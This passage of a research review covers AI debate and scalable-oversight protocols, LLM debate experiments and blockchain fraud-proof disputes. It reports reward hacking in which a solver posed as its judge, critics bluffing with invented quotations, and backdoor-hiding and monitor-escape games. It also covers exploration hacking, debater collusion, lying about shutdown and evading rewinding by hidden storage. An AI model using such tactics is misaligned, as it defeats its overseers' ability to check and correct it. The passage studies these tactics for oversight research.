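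The minimum is the split's fractional block sensitivity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their revision that a split is ρ-stable exactly when this sensitivity is at most ρ, so both protocols accept the same arguments.

For the drug with 66 supporting studies, any 17 form a sensitive block. The solution gives each study a weight of 1/17, for a total of 3.9. If the drug must also have passed a safety review, that review is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1 and the total rises to 4.9. The challenger draws each sub-claim in proportion to its weight, so it picks the review about 20 percent of the time and any particular study 1.2 percent of the time. If all 67 sub-claims were equally likely to be drawn, it would pick the review only about 1.5 percent of the time.

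If the prover's conclusion is false, the sub-claims it answered wrongly must form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ, so the challenger draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The prover then has to defend another false claim one level down. After d levels, the judge catches the prover in a lie with probability at least ρ^(-d).

The challenger doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, but it has to solve the linear program, which can have a constraint for every possible set of sub-claims. In a simple vote, all the supporting studies have equal weight and the solution is a short formula, but an irregular rule with 99 sub-claims could be hard to solve.

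### Ninety-nine papers and five levels

Li and colleagues imagine an AI agent that has written a social science paper and must defend a statistical assumption in it. The assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the agent says that two-thirds do. If each paper's correctness depends in the same way on 99 further claims, and so on for five levels, the complete argument has 99⁵ claims at the lowest level, or about 9.5 billion.

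With ρ = 4 and d = 5, one run of the debate catches a lie with a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. That probability rises to at least about 63 percent after 1,024 runs and about 99 percent after 4,700. In general, Li and colleagues' protocol needs about ρ^d log n runs. Each run takes one human judgement, so a few thousand judgements replace 9.5 billion.

The saving depends on the margin of the vote. If the agent says that only 50 of the 99 papers support it at each level, ρ is 50. The overseer then needs 50⁵ runs (about 310 million), times the same logarithmic factor. Under a limit of 4, the agent would lose immediately.

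When every sub-claim has to be true, as in a logical AND, each one is a sensitive block by itself. All the weights are 1 and ρ equals the number of sub-claims, so ρ^d is the number of claims at the bottom and the protocol saves nothing. Using smaller groups doesn't help. For example, a 1,024-step proof split into four parts at each of five levels stays within the limit of 4, but if one step is wrong, each run has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

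The computational burden falls mostly on an honest prover, which has to answer up to 495 sub-claims correctly in every run, 99 at each of five levels, while a dishonest challenger can pick sub-claims at random. A lying prover can make up its answers, but the honest challenger never has to work out the true ones. The honest side's overhead is therefore small when the claim is false and may be large when it is true.

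The judge also has to be predictable. An honest prover never loses under these rules, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. But if people misjudge one percent of the bottom-level claims in ways the prover can't foresee, an honest prover will lose about 47 of 4,700 runs. The theorem rules this out by defining the human answers as true.

### Why a better protocol would need different assumptions

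Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can work with far fewer judgements. They consider a checker that combines the judge with an honest challenger. It sees the whole argument and can communicate with the prover without limit, but it can learn what people would say about a bottom-level claim only by asking. They show that if the checker asks about m claims, there is a set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they changed, and the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of looking at any of them. When m is much smaller than ρ^d, the checker will usually not notice if exactly those answers change.

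The checker must ask about at least 0.8ρ^d claims to be right 90 percent of the time in both situations. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 819 claims. The protocol needs about 2,360 runs to catch a lie with 90 percent probability, so it could be improved by at most a factor of three in this case.

Doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge needs only one answer, is consistent with this result because the count includes the challenger's questions, and the challenger has to work through the entire argument.

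The proof relies on two assumptions that a future protocol might avoid. The first is that human judgement is a black box, which the checker can question but not examine. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, though they leave open whether a weaker assumption might help. The second is that the challenger does not use its own ability to solve problems. A challenger as capable as the prover might find flaws faster than random draws would.

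### Provers that change their strategy

The two protocols give different guarantees against a strategic prover. In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then responds to it; the resulting outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The order matters because the proof constructs the estimator from the prover's strategy, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times during training for each update of the prover. Whether training reaches the equilibrium has to be tested experimentally, and Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that small models did not reach it.

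Even if training succeeds, the theorem does not cover a prover that follows one strategy while the estimator is learning and switches to another after deployment. The estimator would then be adapted to a strategy the prover no longer uses.

The challenger in the October 2026 protocol follows the same sampling rule whatever the prover does. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy, which a player can adopt without knowing what the other will do. The chance of ρ^(-d) holds in every run, even if the prover changes its behaviour between runs.

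The sampling protocol's guarantee also applies to each question separately, while prover-estimator debate limits only the average error. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, 300 of which concern whether the company should shut it down. A guarantee of at most five percent wrong answers allows 500, so the model could lie about all 300. The sampling protocol would catch each of these lies with high probability if the overseer ran enough debates on each question. The overseer has to run these debates whenever the answer matters, not only during training.

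### Oversight without an honest second AI

The sampling rule takes so little ability to apply that the challenger may not have to be an AI. If a simple rule such as a majority vote combines the sub-claims, an ordinary program that the overseer trusts could calculate the weights and draw the sub-claims. Nobody on the overseer's side would then need to match the prover's abilities to catch it lying. The judge would still have to confirm that each split is valid, meaning that the sub-claims settle the claim above them.

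*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also does not require a truthful AI. It builds on the single-AI proofs of Chen and colleagues for robust computations. The AI computes a long, encoded record of its work, and the overseer saves a snapshot of the AI's state. The overseer then asks for one entry of the record, restores the snapshot and asks for another. Because the AI has no memory of the earlier questions, it cannot adapt its answers to them, just as if it had committed to the whole record in advance.

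If a fraction ε of the human judgements can be wrong without changing the result, the overseer again needs on the order of 1/ε judgements. In a test with an image classifier in place of the human, the overseer made about 76 calls to the classifier, even when the full computation contained 67 million calls. The honest AI's work grows only linearly with the size of the original computation.

But the AI has to carry out that whole computation, and somebody has to write it as a fixed circuit beforehand. For the 99 papers, the computation would include all 9.5 billion bottom-level claims, whereas the prover in a sampling debate splits only the claims that come up. Uniform spot checks are also less efficient here, because the conclusion can change if 17⁵ of the 99⁵ bottom-level answers (about one in 6,700) are wrong, while the exact value of ρ⁵ for this example is only about 880.

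Rewinding fails if the AI can store information outside the snapshot. For example, an agent could record the questions it has already answered in a single file that the overseer forgets to restore. Guan and colleagues state that soundness no longer holds in that case.

### True claims that lose

Under either protocol, an honest prover can lose although it knows the right answer. This happens when it has no argument that is stable enough, or when it cannot answer all the sub-claims of the stable arguments it does have. Three kinds of true claim are at risk:

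- Conclusions of long proofs in which every step must be correct. Doubly-efficient debate can handle these if the debaters are able to write out the whole proof.
- Conclusions that rest on a narrow majority of the evidence, such as 50 papers out of 99.
- Things an AI has learned but can't justify in terms a person could follow. Beth Barnes, in the discussion under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, mentions unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without ever seeing a translated text.

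Barnes considers this a reason not to change one's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She thinks the problem was always completeness, and she does not think prover-estimator debate solves the original examples. She also suggests that honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. They also show how to make an unstable argument stable by backing each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote.

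That method depends on the evidence being independent. If nine independent studies each have a ten percent chance of being wrong, a majority of them is wrong less than once in a thousand times. If all nine rely on the same data set and are therefore right or wrong together, the chance is still ten percent. A dishonest prover could present nine studies that share a faulty data set, truthfully answer every question about what they report, and still reach a false conclusion. Neither debater can expose this by checking the sub-claims, because the error is in the assumption that the studies are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not test that assumption, so the overseer has to establish independence in some other way.

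## Debate experiments with real language models

The theorems about debate assume a reliable judge and an honest debater that finds the best available argument. Experiments with language models simply measure how often a judge picks the right answer after reading a debate. In most of them, both debaters are copies of one model, so they test whether the honest debater wins when the two sides are equally strong. Only a few results address cases where the dishonest debater is stronger.

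### The advantage of defending the right answer

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argue about questions on science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and any quotations, which a program had checked against the text. At each turn, the debaters used the most persuasive of 16 drafts. AI judges picked the correct answer of two 76 percent of the time, and human judges 88 percent. Without help, they were right 48 and 60 percent of the time. In "consultancy", where a single AI argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, the figures were 54 and 78 percent.

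Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament in which 20 debaters of different strengths argued against one another. From the results they calculated Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which the gap between two ratings predicts who wins:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

Each debater received one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. A 200-point lead in rating corresponds to winning 76 percent of the time, and a 400-point lead to winning 91 percent. Debaters did better when they were right, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge was wrong more often as the single AI became more persuasive.

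These figures allow a rough estimate of how much stronger a liar must be to cancel the advantage of honesty. When two copies of the GPT-4-Turbo debater meet, the honest one wins about 76 percent of the time, a lead of 200 Elo points. A liar 200 points better at defending wrong answers would therefore win half its debates, and one 400 points better would win 76 percent. With human judges, the honest debater's lead is about 350 points. The estimate assumes that the Elo formula still holds for such unequal opponents. It also comes from a task that favours honesty, because the program exposes any quotation a liar invents.

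Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but where nothing was hidden from the judge, it was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

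The benefits of arguing sincerely are less clear than those of being right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the advantage described in its title, but an AI judge comparing pairs of arguments tended to rate those that contradicted the debater's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A judge who rewards those qualities could favour the insincere side.

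### Overseers weaker than the systems they oversee

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used Elo ratings to study how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and overseen grows. They had a range of language models play four games, with each model playing both the overseer and the system trying to get past it.

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to find out which player is secretly eliminating them.
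- **Debate:** two debaters defend opposite answers for three rounds, and the judge, who is the overseer, picks one.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** an AI at a fictional company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the events and decides whether the escape succeeded.

Engels and colleagues rated every model in each role of each game and compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat for models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line, and level off once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game with a known best strategy showed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines to the ratings and used them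 to predict how often an overseer succeeds against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | the villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | the model hiding the fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | the monitor | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but 51.7 percent is barely better than the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. As the gap grows further, success in those games generally keeps falling, while debate settles at about 50 percent. The Elo formula shows how steep the fall in the other games can be. If the two sides are equally skilled at equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill, the overseer wins 24 percent of the time at a gap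 of 200 points, 9 percent at 400 and 1 percent at 800.

The predictions already allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. In the evenly balanced game just described, splitting a 400-point gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9 to 6 percent. If the game instead gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, two steps raise the chance from 50 to 58 percent.

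In the debate game, the 400-point gap is between the judge and the debaters. The honest debater and the liar are equally strong, so the result does not measure how well debate works against a stronger liar. In the other three games, the honest player faces a stronger deceiver, with no honest player of the deceiver's strength to help, and the honest side wins about one time in ten.

Those low rates, however, are extrapolated from fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code matches that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest models did not get significantly more than half their faults past the weakest overseers. Stronger models succeeded more often because their faulty programs passed the required tests more often, not because they hid the faults better. The models were also only prompted to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do it better.

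### A critic who knows more than the judge

A later experiment gives a more precise account of what the honest side needs. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one copy of a model solve a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had to argue against its own assessment, and the judge could see the whole problem.

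The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. They compared debate with a version in which only the solver argued. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge itself worked through the question instead of summarising what the debaters had written.

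| Debaters and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in score with a critic | Judge checks for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

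The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. For the third pairing, a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points, which was still significant. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and in the last two pairings it was not. The debaters' lead at solving problems does not explain the pattern, since a 13-point lead in the last pairing brought no benefit while a 9-point lead in the third did. The judges in the last two pairings also stopped checking once a critic had spoken and took its objection on trust.

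Where debate worked, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed nothing. The honest side therefore needed one good objection and a judge willing to check it.

If a critic only has to be better than the judge, it might be much weaker than the model it criticises, which would help an overseer who has no honest AI as strong as the liar. The experiment did not test how weak a critic can be, because the critic was a copy of the solver in all five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings support a hypothesis, not an established law.

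### Human and AI judges

Debate may help people even where it does not help weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. After reading a debate, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. These percentages are consistent with 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 after it. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51 to 49 percent.

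The AI judges knew much more about the topics from the start, so they had less to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false belief in their instructions. Debate between equally strong honest and dishonest debaters then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13 to 8 percent, so both judges still sided with the liar at least 80 percent of the time.

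Debate may still limit how much a dishonest adviser can mislead a judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested AI judges on claims about Covid and the climate. A single adviser improved the judges' accuracy considerably when it was right and reduced it sharply when it was confidently wrong. Both effects were smaller with two debaters, but the accuracy of one judge, GPT-4o, depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first.

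In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the contest between debaters with collaboration. They asked two models that disagreed on an expert-level question to work out exactly where they disagreed, and let either change its answer. Judges then reached 62.1 percent accuracy, against 49.2 percent in an ordinary debate, which is no better than choosing one of the two answers at random. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow their instructions, and they say that a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten both collaboration and debate. A dishonest model could keep its answer and wait for the honest model to change. If the honest model did, the judge would see two models in agreement and have little reason to object.

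### Training a model through debate

All of these experiments used debate to question finished models, but the original proposal was to train models with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with competition mathematics. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, and compared three ways of setting the reward:

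- A weaker AI judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct.
- A critic first writes an objection to the solution, and the same judge then decides. If the solver receives a share r of the judge's eight votes, its reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.
- A program compares the final answer with the true one.

The solver was a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. On problems not used for training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the true answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 points, or about 45 percent, of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the true answers.

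After accuracy peaked, the solver trained with the judge alone learned to fool it, so the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic, and 30 percent of the way through training it did so in about 90 percent of its solutions. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more than the two extra points, because an overseer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked.

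One model played both the solver and the critic, so the two improved together. In preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn, debate did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. These runs are some of the most direct evidence that the honest side has to keep pace with its opponent, although Kenton and colleagues do not report how far the critics fell behind the solvers.

When the solver is wrong, an honest critic can win by exposing the error, but when the solver is right, the critic can earn a reward only by misleading the judge. The solver is right about three-quarters of the time, so in most debates the critic has an incentive to deceive. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions. The critics often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and the instruction did not affect what they eventually learned.

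### Word limits and bluffing

Without a limit on length, the critic's objections grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues therefore capped objections at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward if it went over. This kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and still occasionally dominated. The researchers think that without such restrictions, training by debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge.

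Khan and colleagues had already limited debaters to 150 words per argument for the same reason. The limit applies equally to honest and dishonest debaters, but it may disadvantage the honest ones more. A debater can claim in ten words that a step is wrong, but may need several hundred to show why a subtle step in a long proof is wrong. The limit also doesn't restrict private reasoning, so a stronger dishonest debater can still put more thought into each word.

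When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy. With the normal judge, a reply didn't help, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding on rebuttals. Extra rounds seem useful mainly when the judge can't check an objection itself.

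Training a model to recognise the truth is also easier than training it to convince a judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions, and it became accurate. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. Reinforcement learning does not reinforce honest arguments if they fail to convince the judge.

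### A model that never tries honest play

Debate training can also fail when honest arguments convince the judge, because reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that the model tries. Suppose a model would get more reward for answering certain questions honestly but does so only once in a million attempts. In 100,000 attempts, there is a 90 percent chance that it never answers honestly, in which case training has no honest answer to reward. If it answered honestly once in a thousand attempts, it would give about a hundred honest answers, and training could make them more common.

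A strategic model could exploit this by keeping its honest answers extremely rare on questions where it aims to keep lying. A critic could do the same with objections. For example, it might be able to expose sabotage in research code but never mention it, so that the model writing the code is never penalised. Buhl and colleagues worry about this behaviour, which is called exploration hacking. It would be especially hard to notice if both debaters held back, which would be a form of collusion.

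Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research at an AI company. It relies on the claim that training has come close to an equilibrium, in which neither debater could earn much more by changing its strategy. To support this claim, the company would need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not missing large rewards from strategies it hasn't tried. The company would not have to prove anything about the model's motives, which are much harder to define than a missed reward.

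Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee of this kind. They suggest six possible sources of evidence:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Have a trusted model make many attempts at the same task and keep the best one. If it earns more than the trained model does, the trained model is missing something.
- Use a mathematical analysis of the model's internal workings to estimate whether it stopped improving because it reached an equilibrium or because it stopped exploring.
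- Look for patterns in the model's weights which suggest that some additional training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.
- Study models built to hack exploration, and find out which training methods overcome it.
- Keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that the fixed debater was not hacking exploration.

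The test with a trusted model works only for strategies that the trusted model can find. If the trusted model is much weaker than the model in training, it may miss the honest arguments that the stronger model is deliberately avoiding. The test with a fixed debater requires an opponent that tries to win. A copy of the same model might also hold back during the extra training, and the fixed debater's reward would then stay high because its opponent wasn't trying to win.

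Kenton and colleagues had solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training play each other. After about 40 percent of the training, neither role was clearly still improving. The players may have reached an equilibrium, but the results would look the same if both had stopped exploring.

The same study includes a mild test of whether training can overcome a model's unwillingness. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower than without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, both with debate and with the judge alone. For training to have this effect, the solver must still have given correct answers often enough for them to be rewarded, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong one. A model that had acquired the aim of deceiving during its own training might give wrong answers far more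 consistently, and Kenton and colleagues leave that test to future work.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with correct answers while pursuing a hidden aim by choosing which true claims to present. An exploration guarantee would also miss this debater, because it need not give up any reward.

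## Blockchain disputes that one honest party can win

Some blockchains already run a form of debate between computer programs. Ethereum is too slow and expensive to process every transaction, so systems called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere and post only the results to Ethereum. Anyone who disagrees with a result has about a week to challenge it. If nobody challenges a false result, the attacker who posted it may be able to take the money the rollup holds. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) puts the value held in the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, at over $30 billion in February 2025.

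### Narrowing a disagreement to one step

The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum proposed the method behind these challenges, refereed delegation. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, describe it as follows:

1. Two parties run the same program from the same starting point. Each posts a hash of the computer's final state, which is a short fingerprint of the data that nobody can forge in practice.
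2. If the hashes differ, the referee asks both parties for the hash halfway through. If these match, the disagreement is in the second half, and if not, it is in the first.
3. The referee keeps halving the range until one step is left. The parties agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. One party supplies the data that the step uses, with a proof that the data match the agreed hash. The referee carries out the step and rules against whoever got it wrong.

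Narrowing a dispute over a trillion-step program to a single step takes about 40 rounds of halving, and the referee runs only that step. On Ethereum the referee is a program, so neither party has to persuade a human judge.

One version of doubly-efficient debate also splits the computation in half, and in both schemes honesty takes more compute than lying. Rollups counter this by requiring each party to deposit money with its claim, and a party loses its deposit if its claim is found false.

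Bisection requires exactly one correct state after every step. Two honest parties will then always post the same hashes, so the first difference proves that somebody is wrong. If the steps were judgements, such as whether a study's methods are sound, two honest reviewers might disagree at the first step, and a referee who repeated it would only add a third opinion. This is why debates about such claims need probabilities and a limit on how far errors can spread.

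Even for a deterministic program, the game settles only whether the program ran correctly. If the program is a language model, the game can show that the model gave a particular answer to a question, but not that the answer is true.

### A thousand false identities

An honest party with enough time and money wins any single dispute, but an attacker can post a thousand different false results under a thousand Sybil identities. Canetti and colleagues suggested handling many claims either one after another or all at once, and both approaches are a problem against this attack.

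On Arbitrum, each side has a clock of about a week, as in a chess game, so a single dispute can last two weeks. A thousand disputes in a row could take 38 years. If they all run at the same time, the honest party needs enough money and computing power for all of them. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack that exploits this need a resource exhaustion attack. The honest party gets its deposits back only if it can afford to keep disputing until the end.

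Arbitrum's original protocol allowed each participant only one dispute at a time, which made a different attack possible. The attacker posts a false result under one identity and the correct result under the others. Those other identities then challenge the false result and lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that N identities can delay the outcome by about 2N challenge periods, so ten identities could delay it by about 20 weeks. For this reason, Arbitrum at first let only a short list of well-known parties take part.

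Nehab and Teixeira prevented participants from losing disputes on purpose by having each one commit to the entire history of the computation instead of just the final state. Every later move must match that history, so nobody can sabotage a correct claim by defending it badly. If one defender goes offline, another can take over. Honest participants can therefore defend the same claim without having to trust one another.

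### Tournaments, groups and deposits

Nehab and Teixeira arrange the competing claims in a knockout tournament. Each round eliminates half of them, and the honest party plays only one match per round, so it plays about log₂ p matches against p opponents, or 20 against a million. The tournament can be slow because an attacker may be able to block the honest party's messages for up to a week, and every round has to allow for that.

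*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) shortens the rounds by spreading this one-week allowance over the whole dispute. In the recommended setup, claims play in groups of four, and a claim that fails to win its group gets a mark instead of leaving the tournament. An attacker must block an honest claim's defenders for at least eight hours to make it lose a round. A week contains 21 such periods, so a claim is eliminated when it has 21 marks.

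An attacker that enters a million false claims, each with a deposit of 3 ETH (Ethereum's currency), loses 3 million ETH. The honest party plays three matches in each of 47 rounds, at about 0.05 ETH per match. Including its own deposit, it needs 10 ETH, compared with about 6 ETH against a single false claim.

BoLD, the protocol Arbitrum has used since February 2025, runs all disputes at once so that they finish within a fixed time. It relies on large deposits to make attacks expensive. Hashing the computer's state after every instruction would take too long, so a dispute first narrows the disagreement to a block of transactions, then to a group of instructions and finally to a single instruction. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*, a page on a site that monitors rollups, listed these deposits in October 2026:

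- 3,600 ETH to post a result
- 555 ETH to take the dispute to the second level
- 79 ETH to take it to the third

An attacker can post many false results, force the honest side to answer each one with a second-level deposit, and then stop. To post a hundred false results, the attacker would need 360,000 ETH. The honest side would need 59,100 ETH, with one deposit of 3,600 ETH and a hundred second-level deposits of 555 ETH each. The honest overhead, which is the honest side's capital divided by the attacker's, would be about 0.16.

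Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives a more favourable figure, stating that attackers pay ten times the honest side's marginal costs, so about $100 million is enough to defend against a $1 billion attack. But the deposits in force are too small to produce that ratio. In its detailed analysis of the same deposits, Arbitrum calculates a ratio of 6.46, or an overhead of 0.15, which raises the cost of defending against a $1 billion attack to about $155 million. This calculation assumes very high transaction fees because an attacker can choose when to strike.

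A better ratio would require much larger deposits, because the deposit has to grow by that ratio from each level to the next. With a ratio of 1,000, even a 1 ETH deposit at the lowest level would require a million ETH at the top, about $2.6 billion when Arbitrum did the calculation. Honest parties can pool money for the deposits, but L2BEAT warns that an attacker could steal funds through resource exhaustion.

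Nehab and colleagues compared the protocols under an attack worth 3 million ETH. The single-level versions in the table avoid BoLD's extra deposits by checking a larger final step with a validity proof, a mathematical proof of correctness that takes little work to verify.

| Protocol | Honest side needs | Honest overhead | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament, single-level | 2 ETH | 0.0000007 | 22 weeks |
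| Dave | 10 ETH | 0.000003 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, single-level | 4,000 ETH | 0.0013 | 1 week |
| BoLD, three levels as deployed | 465,139 ETH | 0.155 | 1 week |

The designers of Dave work on a competitor to Arbitrum, but Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, arrives at almost the same figure for single-level BoLD, which Shoup helped design. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the deposit and P the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the honest side needs

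C = (T/B) × P + B

C is smallest when B = √(TP), where it equals 2√(TP). With T = 3 million ETH and P = 1.3 ETH, the honest side needs about 4,000 ETH. If the attacker's budget is a hundred times larger, the defence costs only ten times as much, provided the deposit is also raised tenfold.

Shoup's main objection to Dave is that delaying it costs little. A deposit of 3 ETH can hold up withdrawals for an extra 1.75 days. If users were waiting to withdraw a million ETH, the lost interest at 5 percent a year would be about 240 ETH. In reply to a reader, Shoup estimated the loss under normal conditions at only 1.4 ETH, less than the deposit. In AI oversight, even a much cheaper defence may be useless if a company must decide before the dispute ends whether to release a model.

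Some newer rollups skip the bisection and refute a false result with one validity proof. *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) names Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH among the projects that do this. Shoup estimated in April 2025 that proving an hour's worth of Arbitrum transactions would cost at most 0.8 ETH. The same proof refutes every competing claim, so extra false identities do not make the defence more expensive.

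### Bribes to block the honest party's moves

An attacker can also try to keep the honest party's moves out of the record by bribing block producers. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and the producer of each block decides which transactions it includes.

Berger and colleagues model this as a series of auctions. In each block, the defender offers a fee for including its next move. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the move out. Only the winner of each auction pays. Suppose there are T blocks, the defender has to get N moves through, and the two budgets are D for the defender and A for the attacker. The attacker can then force a win exactly when

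A ≥ D × (T − N + 1) / N

The defender's best plan is to split its budget D equally across the N moves it needs to make, bidding D/N for each. The attacker can let N − 1 moves through, but must win the other T − N + 1 of the T auctions at that price.

A BoLD dispute needs up to 60 moves from the honest side. The one-week challenge period has about 50,000 blocks, so an attacker must win 49,941 block auctions to keep the defender from winning 60. If the attacker is willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what Arbitrum held in early 2025, the defender needs about $12 million, or $200,000 per move, which is an overhead of 0.0012. If the challenge period were one day, the defender would need about $84 million by the same formula.

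The $12 million figure assumes that every block producer takes the highest bid. Berger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2 percent use Ethereum's default software, which ignores bribes and picks the transactions that pay the most per unit of computation. To keep a move out of one of these blocks, the attacker has to fill the block with its own higher-paying transactions, which costs about 60 times what the defender offers. This reduces the amount the defender needs to $5.6 million. The lower figure depends on some block producers continuing to use the default software, which no rule requires.

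A proposed change to Ethereum's rules would help more. If about 20 participants could each add transactions to a block, the attacker would have to bribe all of them, and the defender would need about $600,000.

These estimates cover a single challenge. An attacker could open several at once, and the defender would then have to make more moves. Berger and colleagues leave this case to future work, but their formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If ten challenges raised the number of moves from 60 to 600, the defender would need about $121 million for fees, in addition to its deposits.

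The auction model also assumes that the attacker does not control Ethereum's consensus. An attacker with enough staked ether could block moves without bribing anyone. Rollups allow a week for challenges because the Ethereum community expects to notice such an attack and intervene within that time.

### What one honest party needs

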